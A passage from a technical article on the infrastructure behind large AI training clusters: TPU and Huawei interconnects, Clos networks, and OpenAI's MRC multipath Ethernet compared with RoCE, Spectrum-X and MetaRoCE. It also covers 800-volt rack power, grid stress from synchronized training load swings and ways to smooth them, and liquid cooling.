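The mirrors also let Google use a working cube in place of a faulty one. Every four TPUs depend on one CPU, so a job on 2,048 chips needs 512 working CPUs. If each CPU is available 99.9% of the time, all 512 CPUs in a fixed block are working only 60% of the time. With optical switches, the job can use any 32 working cubes in the pod. An Ironwood pod has 144 cubes, so it can run four such jobs with 16 cubes to spare. On average, only about two of the 144 cubes would have a failed CPU.

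One fault still takes a whole cube of 64 chips out of use, and the job still has to restart from its last saved state.

### Traffic that does not fit

A torus suits exchanges between neighbours, such as a ring all-reduce, but not those in which every chip sends data to every other. Suppose the longest side of the torus has k chips and each link has bandwidth b. Cutting the torus in half across that side breaks two links in every row of k chips, one in the middle and one that loops back. Each half of the row has k/2 chips, so

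bandwidth across the middle, per chip = 2b ÷ (k/2) = 4b/k

Ironwood's links carry 100 GB/s in each direction, and its published bandwidth matches a pod whose longest side is 24 chips. Each chip can therefore send only about 17 GB/s across the middle of the pod, although its six links together carry 600 GB/s. When every chip sends equal amounts of data to all the others, half of it has to cross the middle, which limits each chip to about 33 GB/s. In a torus of 64 chips, the same limit is 200 GB/s per chip, so expert parallelism works much better within a small, compact group of chips than across a whole pod. Google also uses twisted tori, in which the links that loop back connect to shifted positions, which can shorten the longest routes.

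Optical circuit switches can replace the top layer of ordinary switches in a GPU cluster, with each circuit joining one pair of switches in the layer below. Even if two groups of GPUs have enough circuits between them in total, links become congested when too many of those circuits end at the same switch. *Leaf-centric Logical Topology Design for OCS-based GPU Clusters* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for spreading the circuits more evenly. In simulations, the method raised training throughput by up to 19% compared with methods based only on the total bandwidth between groups.

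### Huawei's linked systems

US export controls restrict Huawei's access to advanced chip manufacturing, so the Chinese company uses optics to compensate for its weaker chips. *Huawei Cloud Model-as-a-Service on the CloudMatrix384 SuperPod* (2025) describes the company's CloudMatrix 384, which connects 384 Ascend 910C accelerators in 48 servers as a single scale-up domain. The servers fill 12 racks, so copper can't reach between all of them. One level of switches connects the eight chips in each server, and a second level connects the servers.

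According to *StrataCL* (2026), each 910C has 128 GB of HBM and 3.2 TB/s of memory bandwidth. A GB200 GPU has 186 GB and 8 TB/s. But the Huawei system has more than five times as many chips as a GB200 rack, which gives it 3.7 times the memory and about twice the memory bandwidth.

The system also draws about 560 kilowatts, nearly four times as much as a GB200 rack, according to a 2025 estimate by SemiAnalysis. It performs about 1.7 times as much 16-bit arithmetic, so it needs about 2.3 times as much power for the same arithmetic rate. The firm counted 6,912 400-gigabit optical transceivers. Even at 10 watts apiece, they would use only about 70 kilowatts, an eighth of the total, so the chips must account for most of the extra power.

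Huawei's own tests suggest that the system works well for inference. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that the system, running DeepSeek R1, produced 1,943 tokens per second per chip in decode when each user waited less than 50 milliseconds per token. With a 15-millisecond limit, the rate fell to 538.

Huawei plans to take the approach much further. In September 2025 it announced the Atlas 950, with 8,192 chips, for late 2026, and the Atlas 960, with 15,488, for late 2027. The Atlas 960's Ascend 960 chips use near-packaged optics, according to Huxiu. The Atlas 950 would have nearly as many chips as an Ironwood pod, but about a fifth of the pod's peak 8-bit performance.

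## The network that joins racks into a cluster

Traffic between racks usually goes through electronic switches, which forward data packet by packet. Thousands of transfers share the links at any moment, and a training step may have to wait for the slowest transfer.

### Tiers of switches

The usual layout is a Clos network, or fat tree. Each GPU has its own network card, which connects to a leaf switch. Leaf switches connect to a second tier of spine switches, and large networks have a third tier above those. Because each leaf connects to many spines, traffic between two racks can take many paths.

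Engineers judge such a network by its bisection bandwidth, the rate at which one half of the machine can send data to the other half. With full bisection bandwidth, every card in one half can send at top speed at the same time. Each leaf switch then needs as much capacity towards the spines as towards the cards, so a leaf with k ports connects k/2 cards. A spine with k ports can connect k leaves, which gives

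largest two-tier network = k × k/2 = k²/2 cards

With a third tier, the limit rises to k³/4.

Builders can use fewer switches and cables by oversubscribing the network, which means giving the upper tiers less capacity than the cards below could use. If a leaf switch has 48 ports for cards and 16 for spines, each card gets a third of its full bandwidth when all of them send to other racks at once.

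How much oversubscription reduces performance depends on the collective operation. In an all-to-all exchange, which expert parallelism needs, half of the data crosses the middle of the network. In a ring all-reduce, data crosses the middle only where the ring passes from one half to the other, which can be as few as two places. *RDMA over Ethernet for Distributed AI Training at Meta Scale* (Gangidi, Miao and colleagues, 2024) therefore lists all-to-all as needing full bisection bandwidth and the other main collectives as tolerating oversubscription. Meta gave its network full bandwidth within each zone and deliberately less between zones, and its scheduler placed jobs to minimize traffic between zones. Even in jobs on tens of thousands of GPUs, the largest single collective involved only hundreds.

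### What goes wrong when each transfer takes one path

Most Ethernet clusters for AI have used RoCE (RDMA over Converged Ethernet), a protocol that lets a network card write directly into another machine's memory without involving that machine's processor. RoCE sends all the packets of a connection along one path so that they arrive in order. If a packet is lost, the sender repeats it and every packet sent since. At 800 Gb/s, with a round trip of 10 microseconds, about 250 packets of 4 KB are in flight at a time, so one loss can make the sender repeat about 250 packets.

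Switches choose the path by hashing, a calculation that turns the addresses in a packet into an effectively random choice of uplink. This works well in ordinary data centres, where thousands of small flows spread evenly across the links, but training has a few very large flows. Gangidi and colleagues counted an average of only four connections per GPU during all-reduce, and a single flow can fill a whole link. If 32 such flows choose at random among 32 uplinks, 63% of them share a link with at least one other, and the busiest link usually carries three or four. The collective then runs at a third or a quarter of full speed, because it must wait for the slowest flow.

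NVIDIA measured the effect using 64 H100 servers with 400 Gb/s network cards. On a conventional RoCE network, the median pair of GPUs got 300 Gb/s and some pairs got only 25 Gb/s, according to *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (Khashab, Gran Alcoz and colleagues, 2026), the company's paper on its own Ethernet system.

Choosing better paths can't prevent incast, in which many senders converge on one receiver. This can happen when several GPUs send tokens to the same popular expert. If seven cards send at 400 Gb/s to an eighth, the last switch receives 2,800 Gb/s and can pass on only 400 Gb/s. The excess would fill a 60 MB buffer in 0.2 milliseconds.

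RoCE performs poorly when packets are lost, so operators usually run it on lossless Ethernet. When a switch's buffer is nearly full, it sends a pause message to its neighbour, which stops transmitting. The neighbour's buffer then fills, and it pauses its other neighbours. A pause stops all traffic of the same priority on the link, including packets bound for uncongested destinations.

Araujo, Chow and colleagues (2026), in *Resilient AI Supercomputer Networking using MRC and SRv6*, tested this with seven servers sending to one, alongside an unrelated transfer to an idle server in the same rack. With pauses alone, the unrelated transfer got 30 to 100 of its 400 Gb/s. Adding DCQCN, a common scheme that slows senders when queues grow, reduced the loss to about 25%. But the right DCQCN settings depend on the traffic, and the more aggressive ones left 10 to 20% of the receiver's link unused. Meta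 found DCQCN so hard to tune that it instead controlled congestion through its communication library, which lets receivers decide when senders may start.

Links also flap, meaning they fail and come back, sometimes because of a little dust on an optical connector. The switches must then converge on new routes, which can take seconds or tens of seconds, according to OpenAI's *Supercomputer networking to accelerate large scale AI training* (2026). The link between a card and its leaf switch usually has no substitute, so its failure used to end the job. If each of these links fails once in five years, a cluster with 100,000 of them has a failure every 26 minutes on average.

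The combined slowdown in training can be large, especially when jobs share a network. Khashab and colleagues trained a version of DeepSeek-V3 on 16 servers. Each step took 735 milliseconds on the conventional network and 667 on NVIDIA's system. With heavy traffic from other servers, each step took 1,180 milliseconds on the conventional network and 668 on NVIDIA's. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the background load was severe.

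### Eight parallel networks

OpenAI announced a different design, Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC), on 5 May 2026, after two years of work with AMD, Broadcom, Intel, Microsoft and NVIDIA. All of OpenAI's largest GB200 clusters use it, including the one in Abilene, Texas, and Microsoft's Fairwater supercomputers. The partners have published the specification for anyone to use.

A 51.2 Tb/s switch has 64 ports at 800 Gb/s, so a three-tier network of these switches can connect up to 64³/4 = 65,536 cards. A cluster of 100,000 GPUs would need a fourth tier, an oversubscribed network or several separate networks.

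MRC's designers instead split each 800 Gb/s card into eight 100 Gb/s ports and connect each port to a separate network, called a plane. At 100 Gb/s, the same switch has 512 ports, so two tiers of switches in each plane can connect 512²/2 = 131,072 cards. All eight planes connect the same cards.

| | One network at 800 Gb/s | Eight planes at 100 Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers of switches | 3 | 2 |
| Ports per switch | 64 | 512 |
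| Largest number of cards | 65,536 | 131,072 |
| Switches for that number | 5,120 | 6,144 |
| Switches on the longest path | 5 | 3 |
| Cards under one leaf switch | 32 | 256 |
| Capacity lost to a card when one leaf-to-spine link fails | 3% | 0.4% |

The network of planes has twice as many cards as the three-tier network but only 1.2 times as many switches, which is three-fifths as many per card. It also needs only two-thirds as many optical transceivers per card, because it has two levels of links instead of three. The saving is substantial because transceivers account for more than half the cost of a three-tier network.

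Failures also do less damage. If the link between a card and one of its leaf switches breaks, the card loses an eighth of its bandwidth instead of all of it.

With RoCE, however, this layout would perform badly. A transfer that stays on one path could use only 100 Gb/s, and slower links are easier to overload. The planes are useful only if each transfer can spread over all of them.

### How MRC sends data

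An MRC card gives each connection a set of paths, typically 128 to 256, with the same number in each plane. It sends each packet on a different path from the one before, a technique called packet spraying. Packets therefore arrive out of order, but each one carries the memory address where its data belongs, so the receiving card can write it to memory immediately instead of waiting for earlier packets. The receiver also limits how far the sender may run ahead of the oldest missing packet, so it only has to track a limited range of packets (Sohan, Spada and colleagues, 2026, *The Multipath Reliable Connection (MRC) Transport*).

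Senders choose their paths without coordinating, so some links still get more traffic than others. When a queue starts to grow at a switch, the switch marks the headers of some packets. The receiver reports each mark and the path the packet took, and the sender avoids that path for a while. Older protocols respond to such marks by slowing down. MRC can instead use them to balance the load, because a network with full bisection bandwidth has enough capacity on other paths.

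The exception is the last link to the receiver, where incast happens and no other path would help. OpenAI and Microsoft turn off marking there so that senders don't treat a busy receiver as a bad path. A separate control limits how much data each sender may have in flight, based partly on packet round-trip time.

MRC runs on ordinary Ethernet without pause messages, so switches can drop packets. The receiver's acknowledgements show which packets have arrived, and the sender resends only the missing ones.

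Packet trimming speeds up the recovery of lost data. When a switch has no room for a packet, it can cut off the data and send the header ahead with high priority. The receiver then immediately requests the packet again. The sender can also use trimming to distinguish between causes of loss, since a trimmed packet means congestion and one that disappears completely probably means a broken link.

If a packet is lost, the sender immediately stops using that path and replaces it with a spare from the same plane. It occasionally sends test packets along the old path and starts using it again once enough of them get through. The sender can detect a failure and move to another path in a few tens of microseconds, without any action by the switches.

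MRC's designers therefore turned off dynamic routing, in which switches work out new routes after a failure. They had found that after MRC avoided a broken link, the switches would change the routes and upset the balance of traffic. Dynamic routing is also harder with so many links. Most spine switches have at least one broken link to a leaf at any time, so each leaf would need a separate list of usable spines for nearly every destination.

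In SRv6 source routing, the sending network card writes the whole route into the packet's destination address as a series of 16-bit switch identifiers. Each switch checks that the first identifier is its own, removes it by shifting the address 16 bits to the left, and looks up the next one in a table that never changes.

Fixed routes also make faults easier to find. Software on every server sends test packets to a switch and back, and together these programs check every link in the network once a millisecond. If packets return from the leaf switch but not from the spine, the fault must be in the spine or the link between them. These tests catch software bugs that stop a switch from forwarding packets while it still appears to be working.

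### Evidence from large training runs

Araujo and colleagues describe a fault during a 50,000-GPU training job. An optical transceiver on a leaf switch malfunctioned, and its four links flapped repeatedly. Three of the four servers on those links were part of the job. Throughput for the whole job fell by about 25% for a minute and then returned to normal, and the job kept running on all its servers. It lost the equivalent of about 15 seconds of the cluster's work, whereas Meta estimates that restarting a job on 100,000 GPUs takes about ten minutes.

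During another job, on 75,000 GPUs, operators had to reboot four spine switches. One had stopped forwarding packets while still appearing to work. About a quarter of the connections lost some 580,000 packets in total, and throughput dipped briefly until the cards stopped using that switch. The reboot itself had no visible effect. Before MRC, operators would have had to plan such a reboot carefully around the training job.

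Several links between leaf and spine switches flapped every minute during large runs, with no measurable effect on training. OpenAI now gives repairing them low priority and leaves the links in service while technicians work on them.

In a communication test on 42,000 GPUs, each card reached up to 92 of its nominal 100 GB/s. Each GPU exchanged data with only one neighbour, which loads the network much less than an all-to-all exchange.

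These runs show that MRC works on tens of thousands of GPUs, but all the evidence comes from the companies that built it, which describe selected events instead of giving failure rates. The 50,000-GPU job ran on a cluster with four planes of 200 Gb/s rather than eight of 100 Gb/s. By the same arithmetic, four planes can connect only 32,768 cards in two tiers, so the builders presumably gave the four cards in each server separate networks or accepted some oversubscription.

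Some single points of failure remain. On OpenAI's cards, one optical transceiver carries all four links, so if it flaps, the card loses every plane at once and the connections fail. Araujo and colleagues have seen this in large jobs but say it is rare. MRC also can't help if the card itself breaks.

Other faults on the card's side of the network slow the job without stopping it. After a link between a card and a leaf switch fails, the card has to change the paths of all its connections, and the servers sending to it have to do the same. In production this typically takes a few seconds. If the link loses only some packets, MRC can't identify which end has the problem, so the monitoring software has to find the fault and exclude the plane.

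### Comparison with RoCE on 64 GPUs

No one has published a full-scale comparison between MRC and RoCE. Araujo and colleagues had no large cluster to run one on, so they compared the two on 64 GPUs with AMD's 400 Gb/s network cards. RoCE ran on a single 400 Gb/s network with pause messages and DCQCN, and MRC ran on four planes of 100 Gb/s. Both setups used the same GPUs, cards, switches and total bandwidth.

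In a ring all-reduce with large messages, RoCE with one connection per transfer generally reached only half the possible throughput, because flows collided. Splitting each transfer over several connections helped, but using more than eight added little. MRC with one connection still outperformed RoCE with 16. The choice made little difference for small messages, because delay mattered more than bandwidth.

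All-to-all exchanges already involve many connections at once, so collisions did less harm. MRC was still faster at every message size, especially for large messages. Adding connections made RoCE slightly slower.

The engineers then made the cards discard packets at random. When 0.1% of packets were lost, MRC's all-reduce hardly slowed for large messages, while RoCE performed poorly. At 1%, RoCE was almost unusable and MRC reached about a third of the intended throughput. In large all-to-all exchanges, though, a 0.1% loss barely affected RoCE, because other connections kept sending while one recovered. The test was harsher on MRC than a single bad link in a real network would be, because it dropped packets on every plane, while a bad link would affect only some paths.

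The test doesn't show that MRC doubles the speed of training. Its RoCE network used basic hashing, and operators of large RoCE clusters have found better ways to spread traffic. Meta's 16,000-GPU run for Llama 3, for example, used RoCE and reached an MFU of 41%. Much of the communication also overlaps with arithmetic, so faster transfers shorten the training step by less than the test implies. The test also changed the protocol and the layout together, so it can't show how much each contributed. MRC's larger benefit is probably that network faults no longer stop the job.

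### Alternatives to MRC

InfiniBand, a network technology from scientific supercomputing, is the established alternative to Ethernet. It is also lossless, but a switch sends a packet only after the next switch has confirmed that it has room. Gangidi and colleagues acknowledge that InfiniBand and other proprietary networks perform much better than ordinary data-centre networking. Meta chose RoCE because several companies sell the equipment and because its engineers could reuse their existing Ethernet designs and tools. Araujo and colleagues tested MRC only against RoCE, so it is unknown whether MRC outperforms InfiniBand.

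Ultra Ethernet is an open standard from an industry consortium that began work in 2023. It includes packet spraying, trimming and selective retransmission, and much of MRC's design comes from it. The main difference is that Ultra Ethernet replaces RoCE completely, for scientific computing as well as AI, while MRC keeps RoCE's programming model and supports only the write operations that AI training needs. Sohan and colleagues argue that a completely new standard takes years to mature because it needs new hardware and software. The first version of Ultra Ethernet appeared in June 2025. Version 1.1, from October 2026, adds support for scale-up networks and for collectives that run partly inside the switches (Kerner, 2026, *Ultra Ethernet 1.1 extends the specification to scale-up networks*).

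NVIDIA's Spectrum-X also uses several planes and sprays packets, but the card chooses only the plane. Within the plane, each switch sends each packet to one of the ports with the shortest queues and can react to a broken link within hundreds of nanoseconds. Spectrum-X also keeps lossless Ethernet. Khashab and colleagues report that in more than two years on very large clusters they have seen no pause storms, in which pauses spread widely through the network. This is evidence against the most serious objection to lossless networks, though smaller amounts of blocking could still occur.

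Khashab and colleagues also tested a scheme in which the card chooses both the plane and the path within it, as in MRC. With four all-to-all exchanges running at once on 32 servers, the scheme's throughput for large messages varied between 55 and 80 GB/s, while Spectrum-X reached about 92 GB/s. They do not identify the scheme as MRC, so the result may not apply to MRC.

Spectrum-X may also recover faster when a card loses a link. In a test between pairs of servers, it moved the traffic to the three remaining planes in under 3 milliseconds. In NVIDIA's simulation of 256,000 GPUs with frequent link flaps, the slowest collectives took 20% longer when recovery took up to 10 milliseconds, and 260% longer when it took 300 milliseconds. Links flapped far more often in the simulation than they normally do in clusters, so these are worst-case figures. NVIDIA also offers MRC on its Spectrum-X hardware,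 so the two systems are not strict rivals.

Meta announced its own protocol, MetaRoCE, in August 2026. *MetaRoCE* (Srinivasan, Spring et al., 2026) describes a design much like MRC, with packet spraying and no pause messages, for networks of up to a million GPUs. Each path has its own sequence numbers, so a gap in a sequence means a packet is lost, not just late. In a test on 64 AMD servers, MetaRoCE kept about 86% of its throughput when 1% of packets were lost, according to the trade magazine Open Source For You. That is much better than the third that MRC kept, but the two tests used different equipment and software.

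Most of these designs now spray packets and let the network card respond to faults. They still differ on whether the network should be lossless and how much the switches should control. Operators may also end up with several incompatible protocols. An MRC card can't use MRC to communicate with a card that supports only RoCE. MRC also runs only on the newest cards, according to UCCL, a project that provides similar functions in software and works on older cards.

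Even good packet spraying leaves some congestion. *Load Balancing for AI Training Workloads* (2025) finds that none of the leading methods keeps queues as short as theoretically possible when the network is fully loaded.

### Collectives that adapt to slow links

Some faults slow a link without breaking it. An overheating component or a deteriorating optical part can reduce a GPU's bandwidth for an hour or more without triggering an alarm. Spraying packets across paths can't avoid the problem if the slow part is the network card or its connection to the GPU, because every path is then equally slow. The communication library can still give that GPU less data to forward.

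*MCCL* (Ferrero, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that changes the schedule of a collective operation when a link stays slow. It finds slow links by timing the transfers that training already makes, so it needs no test traffic. A separate controller computes the new schedule, reusing the parts of the old one that still work. The GPUs then agree on which operation will be the first to use the new schedule, and the change takes about 12 milliseconds.

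In simulations of large training runs, adapting to slow links made training up to 4.99 times faster than keeping the original schedule, but the hardware test used only eight GPUs in two servers. The library adapts only collectives that move data without summing it, so it can improve only the all-gather half of an all-reduce.

### How much the topology matters

*On Topology's Role in ML Training Performance* (McClure, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) compares the Clos network with the torus, the grid that Google uses for its TPUs, by calculating the shortest possible time for each collective. It concludes that the Clos is usually better unless all-gather is the bottleneck. An all-gather can use all six links of a chip in a three-dimensional torus, whereas a GPU in the paper's Clos has only one link. If both had the same total bandwidth per chip, the torus would lose most of this advantage.

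For all-to-all exchanges, the Clos network is faster in large groups because it has more capacity between its two halves. If TPU links run at half the speed of GPU links, which is roughly the current ratio, the torus is faster only in groups of fewer than about 50 chips.

The result for all-reduce is less useful because the calculation assumes that each GPU sends its whole message in every round. A group of 128 GPUs needs seven rounds, so each GPU sends seven times the size of the message, compared with about twice its size in a ring. For large gradients, engineers would choose a more efficient method on either topology.

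The Clos network is also more flexible. With full bisection bandwidth, it hardly matters which GPUs a job gets, since a bad choice adds at most four links to a path. In a three-dimensional torus, scattering a group of GPUs at random triples the delay and also triples the transfer time for all-to-all exchanges. Both networks have the same number of links, but the Clos has fewer, larger switches, so it is cheaper unless the price of a switch rises faster than its number of ports.

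*Multi-Plane HyperX* (Wang, 2026) argues that connecting switches directly to one another, without a spine tier, gives shorter paths and better value than a multi-plane Clos.

McClure and colleagues leave queues out of their model and assume that traffic avoids congestion wherever there is capacity. On a real Clos network, whether traffic avoids congestion depends on the protocol. In the 64-GPU test, collisions alone halved RoCE's all-reduce throughput, a loss large enough to cancel many of the differences between topologies.

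## Power delivery and cooling

Because copper links are so short, processors are packed together in the rack, which concentrates power use and heat there. Between NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell generations, the power of each GPU rose by 75%, but the power of a rack rose 3.4-fold because 72 GPUs had to sit close to the same switches, according to NVIDIA's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories*. Even a site with plenty of electricity has to deliver it to that small space and remove the heat.

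### Racks above 100 kilowatts

Most data centres supply 12 to 20 kW per rack. Meta budgets 17.7 kW for each H100 rack, which holds 16 GPUs, according to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026). SemiAnalysis estimates that a GB200 rack needs about 125 kW.

The most widely repeated power figures for a Vera Rubin rack are 190 kW at an efficient setting and 230 kW at the highest. Spheron, a cloud company, traces both to one analyst, Ming-Chi Kuo. NVIDIA's planning guide now gives 227 kW for the highest setting, which supports the second figure. Both figures also fit a report that NVIDIA raised the power of each Rubin GPU from 1.8 to 2.3 kW (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance*). At either level, subtracting the power of the 72 GPUs leaves about 60 kW for the rest of the rack, including the CPUs and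 switches.

The Kyber rack was expected to draw 600 kW, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia wants to kill off AC power in AI data centres* (2025). At the time, the plan was for each of its 144 GPU packages to have four dies, so a two-die version would probably need less power.

The current a rack needs is its power divided by the voltage, or I = P/V. Today's racks distribute power internally at about 54 volts of direct current (DC).

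| Rack | Power | Current at 54 V | Current at 800 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's H100 rack | 17.7 kW | 330 A | 22 A |
| GB200 NVL72 | 125 kW | 2,300 A | 160 A |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, efficient setting | 190 kW | 3,500 A | 240 A |
| Vera Rubin NVL72, highest setting | 227 kW | 4,200 A | 280 A |
| Kyber, 2025 plan | 600 kW | 11,100 A | 750 A |

A conductor with resistance R carrying current I loses I²R of power as heat. Delivering the same power at 54 V instead of 800 V takes about 15 times the current, so the same conductor loses about 220 times as much power. Thicker copper lowers the resistance but takes up space. At 54 V, a one-megawatt rack would need up to 200 kg of copper bars, and its power supplies would need more height than a standard rack has, according to NVIDIA figures reprinted by the trade magazine Motion and Mechatronics.

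### The move to 800 volts

In most AI data centres, transformers lower the grid's voltage to about 415 V AC. Power supplies inside each rack convert this to 54 V DC, and converters in each tray lower it to the roughly 1 V that chips use.

NVIDIA's new design converts AC to DC outside the compute rack, which leaves more room for processors. The rack carries 800 V DC to each tray, where a single converter lowers it to about 12 V right beside the GPU. Converting in one step takes up 26% less area than the usual series of smaller steps. The converter has to be close to the GPU because the last stretch still carries a very high current, which reaches 2,300 A for a 2.3 kW GPU at 1 V. NVIDIA expects the design to improve efficiency between the grid and the chip by up to 5%.

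High-voltage DC is harder to disconnect safely than AC. When a contact opens under load, current can continue through the air as an arc. AC falls to zero 100 or 120 times a second, which helps put the arc out, but DC doesn't fall to zero on its own. The industry specification therefore requires arc detection and connectors that can't be unplugged under load.

StorageReview's *NVIDIA Moves 800-VDC Power Architecture From Concept to Production* gives the timetable as of August 2026. The first product is a power rack that stands beside the compute racks and converts the building's existing AC supply. NVIDIA scheduled its production for the third quarter of 2026. Larger units that supply a whole row are due a year later, and NVIDIA rates them at up to 2 MW per row. From 2029, solid-state transformers are meant to convert medium-voltage AC directly to 800 V DC.

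NVIDIA originally tied full-scale production of 800 V data centres to Kyber in 2027. The power racks make the move to 800 V less dependent on Kyber, because they can also supply Vera Rubin racks in existing buildings.

### Sharing power within a site

Spare power at a site is useful only if it can reach the racks that need it. Ardestani and colleagues describe a 150 MW Meta site with 83,000 GB200 GPUs. Its racks draw power through switchboards rated at about 3 MW each. More than half of the switchboards had at least 160 kW to spare, but 13% had less than 50 kW. This imbalance left 5 to 10% of the power unused. Meta could move some supporting equipment, but moving the GPU racks would have required re-laying much of the optical fibre.

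Giving extra power only to GPUs on switchboards with spare capacity would barely speed up a synchronous job, because those GPUs would still have to wait for the others. For the same reason, when a switchboard approaches its limit, Meta's software slightly lowers the power of every GPU on it instead of sharply cutting power to a few.

In Meta's simulations, lowering each GPU's power limit from the full 1,200 watts to 1,000 reduced its performance by only 5%. The same supply could then power more GPUs, so the cluster's total throughput rose by 9%. Meta initially set the limit at 960 watts, then raised it to 1,020 after measuring actual consumption, which improved performance by another 2 to 3%.

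### Thousands of GPUs pausing together

In synchronous training, all the GPUs start and stop computing together, so their total power draw rises and falls sharply. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a job on 50,000 H100s might draw 35 MW while computing and 7 MW while communicating, switching between the two in milliseconds. Saving the model's state causes longer dips. An ordinary data centre's total load changes slowly because it runs many unrelated jobs. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) reports that inference does not create patterns similar to those of training.

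Power stations have to match supply to demand at every moment, but they adjust their output too slowly to follow sudden swings in load. Even a fast gas turbine changes its output by only 10 to 20 MW per minute, so it would need at least 84 seconds to follow a 28 MW swing. Some grid operators limit how fast a large customer's load may change. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives limits of 10 MW per minute in Alberta and 60 MW per minute in Denmark.

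Regular swings in load can do more harm than a single large one. Grids and generators have natural frequencies at which they tend to oscillate, and small swings at one of these frequencies can build up a large oscillation. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier et al., 2025), engineers from Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA examined this risk using measurements from a large training job on H100s. Most of the variation in power was between 0.2 and 3 Hz, or from one cycle every five seconds to three cycles per second.

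Distant regions of a grid can oscillate against each other below about 1 Hz, and nearby generators can do the same between 1 and 2.5 Hz. Long turbine shafts twist back and forth at about 7 Hz and above, and prolonged resonance can crack them. The measured swings therefore overlap most clearly with grid oscillations. Faster components of the signal are the danger to shafts, and these were weaker in this job but could be stronger in another.

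In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused an oscillation of about 200 MW that ended only when operators took the plant offline. Choukse and colleagues write that this caused no serious disruption, but Jensen and colleagues write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away. A large training job could produce power swings of similar size or larger.

The swings are already wearing out batteries, generators and cooling systems inside data centres far sooner than expected, according to The Star's *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centres* (2026). On 4 May 2026, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets standards for the grid, issued its highest-level alert about computing loads. It had observed sudden drops in load and "significant oscillations that occur in seconds", according to its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026).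 In November, NERC and PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, sent separate proposals to the federal regulator (Patel, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, 2026).

Sudden drops in load are a different problem from the swings in power draw at each training step. *3 GW Off PJM, Again* (Savalia, 2026) reports that data centres on PJM's grid shed 3 GW within seconds in 2026. Smoothing the training load would not prevent data centres from disconnecting during a grid fault.

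### Ways to smooth the load

The simplest remedy is to change the load slowly. Operators can limit how fast a GB200 GPU's power rises or falls. Under Alberta's limit, the 50,000-GPU job would take almost three minutes to go from 7 to 35 MW. That delay is acceptable at the start of a run, but not in every 20-second training step.

GB200 GPUs can also keep their power above a set floor by burning electricity when there is too little work. Choukse and colleagues simulated a floor at 90% of the GPU's rated power and found that the job used 10.5% more energy. For a job that would otherwise average 100 MW, that is more than 10 MW of extra heat. Brief peaks can still reach 110% of the rated power, so the load can vary by 20% of the rating. The floor alone would not satisfy a utility that allows a 100 MW job to vary by only 10 MW.

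The feature also wears out. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* puts its service life at one to two years, depending on use, while Choukse and colleagues call its service life reasonable compared with a GPU's usual five years. Neither source is neutral, since NVIDIA employees co-wrote Choukse's 2025 paper and Oracle was presenting its own alternative.

Oracle's alternative is to fill the pauses with dummy work, usually matrix multiplications. It is difficult to stop this work quickly enough when training resumes, so Oracle's software constantly sends the GPU a tiny test task. If the task has to wait, the GPU is busy, and the software detects this and stops the dummy work within about 5 milliseconds. Microsoft's version slowed training by less than 5%, but it used many CPU cores to monitor the GPUs, and a crash in the dummy work could crash the training job.

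Meta found a simpler method for its 83,000-GPU site. A program runs dummy work continuously, drawing up to 800 watts per GPU. It does less of this work when its instructions start to take longer, which means that real work needs the same arithmetic units. The program uses no GPU memory and slows training by less than 3%. Ardestani and colleagues report that it completely removed the training pulses from the site's load. This is the strongest evidence that software can solve the problem at scale, although the method still wastes electricity.

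Energy storage avoids most of this waste by charging during pauses and discharging during computation. Covering a two-second pause in the 50,000-GPU job takes at most

28 MW × 2 seconds = 56 megajoules, or about 16 kWh

Shutting down the same job at 10 MW per minute takes about 650 kWh, over 40 times as much. Choukse and colleagues therefore recommend storage in the racks for the regular swings and the GPUs' own controls for the rare long ramps. Rack storage also protects the equipment between the rack and the grid, while a battery at the site's entrance protects only the grid.

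The capacitors in NVIDIA's GB300 racks can cover a change in power for only about 60 milliseconds. Jensen and colleagues built a prototype that adds a battery. It spread an 80% drop in power over more than 30 seconds without any dummy work or changes to the training software. The prototype was rated at 10 kW, less than a twentieth of the power of a Vera Rubin rack.

Overlapping communication with computation also makes the power load steadier, because GPUs that keep computing while data moves do not drop to idle. The same scheduling raises MFU.

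### How liquid cooling works

Nearly all the electricity that enters a rack leaves it as heat. The flow of coolant needed to remove this heat is

flow = heat ÷ (specific heat × temperature rise)

Cooling a 227 kW rack with air that warms by 10°C would take about 19 cubic metres of air per second, equivalent to a 50 km/h wind blowing through the front of the rack. Cooling it with a mixture of water and glycol would take less than 6 litres per second for the same temperature rise.

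The coolant flows through channels inside cold plates, which are metal blocks that sit directly on the chips. Manifolds, the pipes that run up the rack, divide the coolant among the trays and collect it again. Quick connectors join each tray to the manifolds and seal themselves when a technician pulls the tray out. A coolant distribution unit pumps the liquid around this loop and transfers its heat to a separate loop for the building.

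Each part of a liquid cooling system adds ways for it to fail. Coolant with the wrong pH gradually damages cold plates and manifolds, so coolant distribution units monitor it, according to the hardware review site ServeTheHome. One unit can cool up to 2 MW, according to TechSpot, or eight Vera Rubin racks with a total of 576 GPUs. The units have spare pumps because a pump failure could affect all of those racks. The spares have to take over quickly. If a 227 kW rack held 50 litres of coolant and the flow stopped, the coolant would warm by more than 1°C per second.

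A large cluster is likely to have coolant leaks because it has so many connectors. A GB200 rack has 27 trays, each with one connector for incoming coolant and one for outgoing, so a cluster of 100,000 GPUs has about 75,000 connectors. If one in 1,000 leaked each year, technicians would have to deal with a leak about every five days.

### Trouble in the first GB200 racks

The GB200 rack had problems with heat and leaks. In November 2024, *Nvidia Customers Worry About Snag With New AI Chip Servers* (Liu and Gardizy) reported that the GPUs overheated when connected together and that NVIDIA had asked suppliers to change the rack's design several times. DCD, a data-centre trade publication, reported similar trouble with the 36-GPU version. Taiwanese server makers called the rumours speculative and said production was on schedule (Wccftech's *Taiwanese Server Manufacturers Deny Overheating Issues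 with NVIDIA’s GB200 AI Servers*). NVIDIA did not deny the redesigns and called such changes "normal and expected".

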